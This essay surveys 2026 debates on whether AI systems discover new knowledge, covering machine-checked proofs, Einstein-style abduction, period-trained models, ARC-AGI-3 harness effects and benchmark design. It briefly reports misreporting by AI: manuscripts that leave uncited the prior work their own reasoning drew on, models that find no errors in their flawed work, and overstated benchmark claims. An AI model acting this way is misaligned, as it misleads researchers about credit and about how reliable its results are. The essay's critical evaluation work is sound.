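On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the same experts found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

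A similar argument had arisen in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about the progress he had made with Alpöge. They were following a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. Buckmaster and Alpöge published a stronger solution in November, on the same day as the Riemann proof.

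Xie's survey suggests that the omissions are common and that ignorance of the earlier work does not explain all of them. One October manuscript, on the equations for a cloud of charged particles moving at close to the speed of light, uses a technique closely related to work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. Their work comes up six times in OpenAI's published summary of the model's reasoning, but the manuscript never cites it. The summary for a proof about spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet, likewise mentions two earlier papers that the manuscript leaves out.

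If a person left earlier work uncited like this, colleagues would call it misconduct or at least bad manners. The missing citation makes the model's share of the ideas look larger than it was. The earlier work also supports critics who say that these systems work by extending what people have written, and they are right about that much. They would be wrong to conclude that the model added nothing, because Cheverry and Ibrahim had not proved the theorem, and a theorem that nobody had proved is a new result whether or not its author cites anyone.

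People have also begun to use ideas from machines in their own proofs. Pass started from a lemma that a machine had found and credits OpenAI for it. Xie took a lemma from a manuscript about circuits with three layers of logic gates and used it to prove a similar limit for circuits with any fixed number of layers. People would have no reason to build on these proofs if they only rearranged what specialists already knew.

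### A proof that nobody has read

When Lean accepts 17 million lines that no person understands, it is fair to ask what anyone now knows. Mathematicians have faced milder cases before. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check almost 2,000 cases. The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills well over 10,000 journal pages, and few people, if any, have mastered all of it. But someone understood the strategy of both proofs, and people wrote every part of the classification. There may be no one who wrote or understands much of the Riemann proof.

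By the traditional definition of knowledge, people now know the Riemann hypothesis, because it is true, they believe it, and they have excellent grounds for believing it. Several independent checkers agree, and the statement they checked is the one mathematicians meant. These grounds do not include following the argument, but most people also trust calculators without following the calculation, and mathematicians often cite theorems from other fields without following the proofs. Hundreds of theorems begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and since November none of them has needed that condition.

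People lack an explanation of why the Riemann hypothesis holds. Mathematicians value proofs largely for such explanations, because the methods can be used elsewhere, and a bare certificate that the hypothesis is true doesn't help anyone prove a different kind of theorem. In that sense the Riemann proof has added less to mathematics so far than the 13 pages on matrix multiplication, although it settled a far more famous question. Three mathematicians in Amsterdam published their own account of those pages 20 days after the date on the manuscript, and eight days later Pass had turned the manuscript into an explicit algorithm.

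## Can a model invent a concept its training data lack?

The famous theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 answer questions people had already asked, using terms people had already defined. According to the third view of machine knowledge, such systems can find results like these but do not come up with new concepts.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, make this case for physics. They sort discoveries into three rough kinds:

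| Kind of discovery | Examples from people | Examples from AI |
|---|---|---|
| New solution or capability | Transistors | Protein structures, weather forecasts |
| New equation or law | Kepler's laws | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
| New principle or mathematical framework | Calculus, field theory | None |

The table dates from July 2026, but mathematical results from the following autumn are consistent with it. In a survey of OpenAI's October manuscripts, Xie found new techniques but no new foundational theory.

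Shalyt and colleagues think models can be original, since a large enough search easily turns up new ideas, but that it is hard to judge which odd idea deserves years of work. The few physicists who do this well seldom write down how, so models have little text to learn it from. Shalyt and colleagues also think that training pulls a model's answers towards what a field already believes. This point looks weaker since OpenAI's model went against the common expectation on matrix multiplication. But a proof settled that question, and nobody has a similar way to check whether a new idea is worth pursuing.

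The lack of examples of models inventing new concepts is weak evidence that they can't, because people rarely invent them either. Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that physics has few simple, testable theories left to find, in which case even a machine as good as Einstein would have nothing to show.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that relates a model's discoveries to the number of facts that occur only once in its training data. Suppose 1,000 documents state one fact each, and 200 of those facts occur once. A standard estimate then gives the next document a 20 per cent chance of stating a fact that none of the others contain. A model whose probabilities match the data will put about 20 per cent of its probability on statements it never saw, some of which are discoveries and the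 rest false. If each plausible unseen statement has a one in five chance of being true, the model produces four falsehoods for every discovery, and at most 4 per cent of its output consists of discoveries.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this theory by training models on data with different shares of facts that appear only once. The models had to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, or changes to DNA that would alter a gene's activity. The correct answers came from research published after the models' training data ended. Models trained on a larger share of once-only facts made more discoveries. This is good evidence that models find new results, but the theory assumes a fixed list of possible statements, and it counts a discovery as a true statement on that list that is missing from the training data. A new concept would add statements to the list, which the theory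 does not cover.

### Einstein's falling man

The best-known argument that language models cannot take this further step concerns general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes it in *LLMs can’t jump* (2026). It has six steps:

1. To invent general relativity, someone had to find its axioms, the principles from which the rest follows.
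2. Induction could not supply them, because the old theory of gravity left almost no error to learn from.
3. Deduction could not supply them, because axioms are what deduction starts from.
4. That leaves abduction, or guessing at an explanation.
5. Einstein's abduction came from imagining what a body would feel.
6. Language models have no bodily experience to draw on, so they cannot make this kind of jump.

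The second step is that Newton's theory worked very well. Its only known failure was that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicted. Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times in a century, so the theory was wrong by about 8 parts in 100 million. Astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. Zahavy argues that a system that learns by reducing its errors would have done the same, because adding a planet is a much smaller change than rebuilding space and time.

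Zahavy argues against Schmidhuber's idea that discovery is compression, but the idea explains more than he allows. Newton's theory uses two kinds of mass, one for how hard a body is to accelerate and one for how strongly gravity pulls it. By Einstein's time, experiments had shown that the two are equal to within one part in a billion. If the first mass is already listed for 1,000 bodies, listing the second to nine digits takes about 30,000 more bits. Stating that the two are equal makes the second list unnecessary. However, Newton had already made that saving, and it did not lead him to general relativity.

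Einstein did have an error to work on, but it was a contradiction between two theories rather than an error in the data. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, whereas in special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory, no influence travels faster than light. If the Sun vanished, the Earth would leave its orbit immediately under Newton's theory, but at least eight minutes later under special relativity. Zahavy accepts that a model could find this contradiction, much as it finds a bug in a program, but says that finding an error is different from knowing how to fix it. To narrow this gap, Shalyt and colleagues suggest that a system could propose provisional axioms, derive their consequences and revise the axioms whenever they lead to a contradiction.

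Zahavy also concedes that a current model, given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, could plausibly deduce all of general relativity. It might even avoid a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but abandoned them because they wrongly concluded that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. A program that dropped one assumption at a time might have found the error much sooner.

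So the argument depends on where the assumptions came from. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone falling off a roof feels no weight. Conversely, a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects hit the floor, just as on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, a claim known as the equivalence principle. Zahavy argues that the remembered feeling of weight connected the two, and that nothing in the language of physics did. He therefore recommends building simulated worlds in which an AI system can act, for example by cutting the lift's cable and observing what happens.

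This is the weakest part of the argument. It rests on one scientist's recollections, which can show that a route exists but not that it is the only one. Zahavy also says that the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus already test the ability to leap from a few examples to an explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved nearly all of the second set of puzzles, so by Zahavy's description models can do part of what abduction requires. It is still disputed whether they can come up with an idea like the falling man in the first place.

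### Routes without a body

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises two replies to Zahavy and adds a third. In one reply, Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum field theory, in which particles carry forces, and asked what kind of particle could carry gravity.

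- Gravity has unlimited range, so the particle must have no mass.
- Particles have a property called spin. A carrier with spin 1, like the photon, makes like charges repel each other, but masses attract.
- A carrier with spin 0 would produce attraction but would not bend light, and gravity does bend light.
- Spin 2 gives attraction and bends light. All energy must then produce gravity, including the energy of gravity itself. Adding that correction, then the correction to the correction, and so on, leads to Einstein's equations.

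This derivation does not use the thought experiment of a man falling off a roof, and the fact that all bodies fall alike follows from it. That weakens the claim that axioms cannot be deduced, since an axiom in one formulation of a theory can be a theorem in another. It does not show that a model with the knowledge of 1911 could have succeeded, because quantum field theory did not exist then and astronomers first measured the bending of light by the Sun in 1919.

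In the other reply, Michael Farmer accepts that most scientific abduction may need contact with the physical world but makes an exception for "identity abduction", the recognition that two things people had studied separately are the same. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, calculated from electrical measurements how fast an electromagnetic wave should travel. The answer was within 2 per cent of the measured speed of light, and he concluded that light is such a wave.

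The equivalence principle may be another case, since it identifies gravity with acceleration. If it is, current systems are closer to Einstein than Zahavy thinks, because models already make useful connections between separate fields, as in the proof about Thompson's group F. But they have not yet shown that they can do what Einstein did with the connection. Newton knew that inertial and gravitational mass were equal and treated this as a fact about bodies, while Einstein took it as a clue to what gravity is.

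Balani and Panda's own example is Max Planck's work on the light that hot objects give off. Classical physics gives every possible vibration of the light in a hot oven the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant. There is no upper limit to the frequencies, so the total energy would be infinite. In 1900 Planck assumed that matter exchanges energy with light of frequency ν only in packets of size hν, where h is a new constant. The average energy then becomes

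kT × x/(eˣ − 1), where x = hν/kT

When the packets are small (x = 0.1), the average energy is 95 per cent of the classical value. It falls to 58 per cent at x = 1 and to only 0.05 per cent at x = 10. High frequencies contribute almost nothing because a whole packet requires too much energy, so the total energy is finite.

According to Balani and Panda, the infinite prediction forced Planck to change the rules, and neither data nor logic could have supplied the new ones. Historians such as Martin Klein argue instead that the infinity played little part in Planck's thinking in 1900, and that he first guessed a formula that fitted new measurements, then introduced the packets to derive it. If so, Planck had plenty of data, and the case is much less like Einstein's. Neither account includes any bodily experience, so Planck counts against Zahavy's fifth step either way. Zahavy does allow that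 other strong intuitions, such as Kepler's conviction that the Sun must be central, can drive a discovery, but a system could hold a conviction like that without a body.

Balani and Panda argue instead that models lack a physical penalty for mistakes. They propose that a system can produce a genuinely new axiom only if larger errors use up more of its physical resources. A language model with fixed weights uses as much energy to print a wrong word as a right one. Its uncertainty about the next word doesn't reliably show whether it is wrong, either. In experiments by Ahmed Gamal Eldin that they cite, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered every question about established results, but only 17 per cent of those that required extrapolation. Its average uncertainty differed by less than 0.02 bits between the two sets of questions.

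That is a good reason not to trust a model's confidence, but it does not explain abduction. The old theory led Planck into years of failed work, but nobody has shown that a brain uses more energy when its theory is wrong. The criterion also applies only to a fixed model that works alone. Errors have consequences when training changes a model's weights after a wrong answer, or when a proof checker rejects a proof and the model has to try again. Balani and Panda describe two experiments that could refute their criterion but have not run either.

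### Models that have never read Einstein

These arguments all use history to predict what a machine could do. Early in 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing this directly by giving an AI system everything people knew before 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity. Zhang (2026) describes the proposal in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*.

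A more detailed proposal, the Einstein test, can be applied to any great discovery. A committee of experts chooses the discovery without telling the system's developers, then collects what people knew before it. The system learns only from that material. Another team acts as its research assistant, supplying the result of any experiment the system requests that people could have done at the time. The system passes if it reaches a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. The hardest part may be wording the question without giving hints, because the experts know which facts turned out to matter.

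The date in Hassabis's version makes it a poor test of Zahavy's argument. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a system that knew all the physics of 1910 would already have the idea that Zahavy argues no language model could reach. It would have to work out the rest of general relativity, most of which Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly manage.

An earlier cutoff avoids this. Michael Hla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes one version of a model trained on text from before 1900. This version has 3.29 billion parameters. Hla trained it on general text, then on five passes through a collection of old physics texts, and planned two further stages, one to teach it to answer questions and one of reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. *Machina Mirabilis*, the project's main report, describes giving the model observations from the experiments that led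 to quantum theory and relativity. The model sometimes replied that light consists of definite amounts of energy, and that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla concluded that it showed glimpses of intuition but was too small to reason properly.

These replies are intriguing but weak evidence that models can invent concepts. Newton had thought that light consists of particles, and nineteenth-century books discuss that theory, so a sentence about definite amounts of light is close to what the model had read. Planck's and Einstein's idea also included a rule, that the energy of each packet is h times the frequency, and nobody can test the idea without it. A prompt that describes the right experiments also supplies part of the discovery, since Einstein's main achievement was choosing to think about the falling man.

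Modern knowledge could also have leaked in. mhla notes that the standard version of the base model "includes some post-1900 data", which is why the physics model starts from a separate, stricter one. Reinforcement learning is another possible source of leakage. If a modern model scores the answers, it can reward the old model for moving towards modern physics, even if all the training text is old.

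*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, Talkie, with the same problems. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. Its output includes facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, despite a filter for anachronisms. A modern Claude model also judged its answers during later training, which Levine and colleagues accept makes its behaviour less true to its period. An earlier version picked up the modern habit of answering in lists.

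Talkie cannot show whether a model would invent light quanta or the equivalence principle, because both were in print long before 1931. Levine and colleagues suggest other targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent. They did run a test on computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. They showed models a few short Python programs and asked for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some, but every correct answer was a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model saw a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, but people understood secret codes long before 1930. Results improved slowly with model size, and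 Levine and colleagues say the ability is still far from notable.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care over leakage. When they trained their model, TypewriterLM, to answer questions, each answer could contain only words from an old document, plus a short list of common words such as "the". They also compared several historical models on standard tests. One consists of school science questions, most with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The last column below shows the share of questions each model would have to answer correctly without guessing to get its score, if it guessed the rest.

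| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | Score | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 16% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 24% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 41% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 34% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 70% |

Some of the questions are unfair to a model whose knowledge stops at 1900, but the scores still show why failures by such models are weak evidence that language models can't invent concepts. A model that knows a sixth of school science would fail to invent relativity even if language models could invent concepts in principle. Failure would be informative only if the model could solve hard problems in the physics of its time.

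*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), a study of historical cosmology, describes a model with 110 million parameters trained only on text that placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally produced phrases close to the idea that the Earth moves, but it could not sustain an explanation for several sentences. The study suggests that the model may have learned the necessary ideas but been too small to connect them.

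Old text is also scarce and of poor quality. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer transcription programs are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts. About 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text comes from one collection of digitised books, and the scientific papers of the Royal Society make up 0.13 per cent. All of it is in English, while Einstein and Planck wrote in German. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model as capable as GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than those that now prove theorems.

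### Good predictions and wrong laws

Other researchers have avoided the shortage of old text by using simulated data. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The formula they found made no physical sense, and it changed when they used a different set of solar systems.

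This result favours the third view and counts against the idea that good prediction forces a learner to find the underlying law. The network seems to have learned shortcuts for continuing an orbit, which Zahavy cites as a risk of all inductive systems. But some of Finzi and colleagues' networks probably did learn the rule of their cellular automaton, so the result does not show that networks can't find laws. Vafa's network also didn't need to work out forces, since it got the orbits right without them, much as astronomers did from Kepler until Newton.

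Zhang invented worlds with different physics to test whether stronger models can work out unfamiliar laws. In one, force produces speed instead of acceleration (F = mv rather than Newton's F = ma). A model received 12 observations in everyday language, such as that a block moves at its full steady pace the moment someone starts to pull it. It had to find a small set of rules that explained them all, without using words such as "mass", "velocity" or "Newton". In separate sessions, it then restated its rules in a usable form, predicted what would happen in new situations and looked for its own mistakes. Each model made five attempts.

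| Model | Found the right rules | Also restated them and predicted correctly | Also organised them well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Zhang counts only the last column, which gives 6 successes in 15 attempts. The first column matters more for the question of discovery. In 11 of the 15 attempts, a model found laws that contradict nearly everything about motion in its training data, which counts against the claim that models only repeat the physics they were trained on. Gemini went back to Newton's law in all four of its failures, which supports the claim.

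The hardest world had a single rule, that every quantity people can measure directly loses 1 per cent of its value each second. No model passed in 15 attempts. They nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often got the size wrong by using ordinary physics. For example, a wheel turning 100 times a minute should slow to about 37 turns a minute after 100 seconds, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. A model that instead took 1 per cent a second off the wheel's energy, which depends on the square of its speed, would get about 61. In at least two thirds of the attempts that contained a mistake, the model reported none when it reviewed its own work.

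These tests don't require a new concept. The correct rules for the first world use only force, speed and mass, all of which are in the observations, and a constant percentage loss is also a familiar idea. The successes therefore show that models can find new laws using existing concepts, as the third view predicts, while the failures come more from poor calculation than from a lack of imagination. Stronger models have appeared since Zhang's test.

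A test based on the history of science comes closer to showing whether a model can invent a concept. Scientists sometimes keep an equation but change their understanding of what it means. Before 1905, Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already used the formula for time that now belongs to special relativity. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the formula converts 10 years for one observer to 8 for the other. Poincaré called the result a fictitious time, but Einstein said it was real time and that the two observers would age differently.

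*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests whether a language model can tell which of two competing theories is a reinterpretation. It gave an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters five pairs of theories, three from history and two made up for the test. The model was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names in place and 48 per cent of the time, about chance, when the names were replaced. It still recognised relativity from its formula. The model was evidently remembering how the episodes had turned out. That favours the critics, but one fairly small model and five pairs are limited evidence, and recognising a reinterpretation differs from inventing one.

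### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that a machine can form concepts people lack comes from chess. AlphaZero did not learn its patterns from human players, and in 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, searched its network for patterns that were new to people.

Researchers first searched the internal numbers of the chess program AlphaZero's network for combinations that distinguished positions where one kind of plan was best from positions where it was not. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to a weaker version of the program by showing that version example positions until it chose the same moves as AlphaZero. They also discarded concepts already found in human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions of the same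 kind. All four did better on the new positions.

The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, it is strong evidence that a network can learn things that did not come from people, and some evidence that machines create knowledge people can then use. It is less clear that these were new concepts in the full sense, because the grandmasters learned to find better moves, not to ask a question about chess that they could not have asked before. The patterns had no names, so the researchers taught them with examples.

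AlphaZero also had an advantage over Einstein, because the rules of chess scored every idea it tried. A language model that practises on proofs with an exact checker gets similar feedback, and it too may be using ideas that nobody has named. Mathematicians who work through the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis will have to look for any such ideas much as Schut and colleagues did, by taking apart something that works and asking why it works.

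## What the argument means for measuring AI capability

Anyone who tests an AI system has to decide how well one result predicts performance on other tasks. People who think models only match patterns tend to expect a failure on unfamiliar problems to last, while those who think models create knowledge tend to expect a striking success to carry over to other work. In 2026, both expectations proved wrong on the same test.

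### Games that nobody explains

The test is the third version of François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March and described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of small video games without instructions. On each turn, a model receives a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press one of a few keys or click on a cell. It has to work out what the keys do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

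The score depends on how many actions the player takes. The foundation first tested the games on about 500 members of the public. A model gets 100 per cent only if it finishes every level with no more actions than the median person who finished that level.

People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. The best frontier model at the launch scored 0.51 per cent, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the same month, concluded from an earlier preview of the games that even systems good at fixed puzzles lack "the autonomous learning capabilities central to human intelligence". The foundation argued in its paper that models which reason at length are still tied to the kinds of task they trained on.

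The scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize now runs models with two different harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also uses features that the model's developer designed to preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The figures below come from ARC Prize, from Zeng and colleagues, and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

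| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The last two columns describe the same models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives scores for different amounts of reasoning, and at the "low" setting the two scores were 17.5 and 98.0 per cent. The adapted harness gives the model no information about the games, so the difference must come mostly from how well the model keeps track of its own thinking.

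The low scores in spring and summer therefore measured the software around the models as well as the models themselves. OpenAI reported that two settings tripled its ARC-AGI-3 scores. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent on the public games without changing the model. In their harness, the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan. They deserve part of the credit because they supplied that method. But Sol was already on sale in July, and anyone who concluded then that it could not work out unfamiliar rules was wrong.

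ARC Prize predicted more specifically that an AI might finish the games but would need many more actions than a person. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It invented its own shorthand for each game to record where things were, which cell to click for each operation and what to do next.

Gary Marcus has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he was pleased to see such a model. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the system impressive but added that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

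The opposite mistake, exaggerating progress, also appeared in September, when OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model "saturates" the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the company was declaring an era of artificial general intelligence based on a score that fell to 62.7 per cent in the benchmark's own software. The 62.7 per cent score is the right one to compare with Sol's 7.78 per cent, and it is still a large rise in two months.

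The larger problem with the announcement is that it generalizes from these games to everything else. Even ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Mowshowitz likewise found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wants.

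### Problems a model has not met

To find out whether a model can handle something new, testers need problems that were not in its training data. They can use events that happened after training ended, as in the forecasting test with Kickstarter projects, or they can keep the problems secret.

The foundation believes that developers' models learned a shortcut for beating the first two versions of its test, even though it kept the official puzzles private. Its evidence includes a run of Google's Gemini 3. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt did not mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour. Gemini still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches ARC's colour code.

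A model can get that far without seeing a private puzzle. Its developer can have it write new puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically and train on the successes, millions of times over. Eventually almost every private puzzle resembles one it has practised on. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for the second version. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5, then the best verified commercial model, had scored 37.6 per cent (ARC Prize, 2025), though probably on different puzzles. A network as small as the 76-million-parameter model cannot know much about anything else, so a score at that level is weak evidence of general ability.

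Private problems must therefore also differ from public ones. For the third version, the foundation tested for novelty by comparing the lengths of programs that solve the games, which applies the idea that a pattern is a short description. If one program can solve two games and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar.

The test is lenient, though. Suppose each game takes a 100-line program. The pair fails only if a single program of 100 lines or fewer solves both, so the second game needs no extra code. Two games that share three quarters of their solution would need about 125 lines together and would pass.

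In some subjects, testers have no new problems to keep secret from models. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test of how well models can answer like writers from 1831 to 1930, using answers from books, letters and newspapers of the time. They avoided famous authors, then checked whether models had memorised the sources anyway. From 16 of the books they chose 60 names that nobody could guess, such as those of fictional characters, and asked four models to fill in the missing name in each passage. All 240 attempts were wrong. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 1.2 per cent would be unlikely to produce that result.

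A model may remember the gist of an argument even when it can't recall a name, which is harder, so the check can't rule out every kind of memory. Underwood and colleagues share only a sample of their questions online, but they accept that no historical test can be truly secret, since "the past is finite". The Einstein test has the same weakness with any modern model, because the committee can hide which discovery it chose but can't hide the discovery itself from the model.

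A tester who has to use known material can disguise it. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues) turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without the vocabulary of their field, and a model has to reconstruct the solution. This blocks recall by keyword, but a strong model may still recognise the structure of a famous problem, as one recognised relativity from the formula alone. It is safer to change the problem so that the famous answer is wrong, as in the tests that reverse a word problem or invent different laws of physics.

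### Counting the attempts

A score means little unless the reader knows how many tries produced it. Suppose a model wins half its games and scores nothing in the rest, for an average of 50 per cent. If the tester reruns every lost game once and keeps the better result, the average rises to 75 per cent, although the model has not improved. Zeng and colleagues used a similar rule, rerunning any game that scored below 80 with a different model or setting and keeping the higher score. They stated the rule, so a reader can allow for it. Similarly, a reader can work out a success rate from OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 attempted problems.

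ARC-AGI-3 goes further by scoring programs on how many actions they take. A program that presses keys at random can eventually finish a level, but it gets almost no credit because it takes far more actions than a person would. The designers also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure that luck alone could not beat any level after the first.

Testers should also separate the contributions of the generator, the verifier and the people who designed the system, by changing one and holding the others fixed. ARC Prize's two harnesses are an example, since the software changes and the model does not. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built competition entries around an open-weight Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and scored 87.22 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 one. His agents tested guesses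 about a game's rules with a few actions at a time and kept files of what they had confirmed or ruled out. He attributes the scores to many complementary choices in design and training. Testers should not credit the scores to Qwen alone, or treat Qwen's score without the rest of the system as the limit of what the model can do.

### Who chooses the experiment?

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, do the reverse and vary only the researcher. They wanted to measure how well models design experiments and learn from the results, separately from their coding ability. The person or model under test describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs it and reports back. The agent is not told whether its instructions come from a human or a machine.

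Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing the text to train a language model on. They wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them secret. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two for each task, and the best expert attempt at each task became the standard. If that expert needed all 40 hours to reach a result and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

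Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt. The uncertainty range is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because results differ greatly between the eight tasks. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. If we ignore time and look only at the quality of the final result, the doubling time is 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models' speed at matching an expert's result has therefore improved much faster than their ability to surpass it.

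The study also measured how much of this depends on a good verifier. Normally the researcher can see how each attempt scores on a validation set. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores and the scoring method, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but it fits the pattern from mathematics, where models do best when they have a reliable external check on their answers. The transcripts are also consistent with this. The best human experts first measured how much results vary between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

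Jaffe and Sherburn then had an AI labeller search the literature and sort 540 model submissions into four classes of novelty: tuned settings within a known recipe, a new combination of known parts, a known part with its structure changed, and a part not found in the literature. None of the 540 fell into the last class, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs.

This does not show that models only recombine, because the experts, who had 40 hours to raise a score on one chip, did not invent new components either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent were new combinations and 8 per cent had a changed part. To show that models lack an ability that people have, a test needs tasks on which some people demonstrate it. The study also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, which Shalyt and colleagues consider the hardest part of science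 to learn.

### Rating ideas

In other studies, experts judge novelty directly. In the best known, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked 49 specialists in language technology to write one research idea each and had a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose ideas on the same topics. Another group of 79 specialists rated the ideas without knowing where they came from. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas scored 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The human ideas seemed slightly more feasible.

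The ratings measure how new an idea seems on paper. In 2025 the same group asked 43 researchers to carry out ideas from both sources, which took each of them over 100 hours. Other specialists then reviewed the short papers blind. The scores of the AI ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, which now ranked higher.

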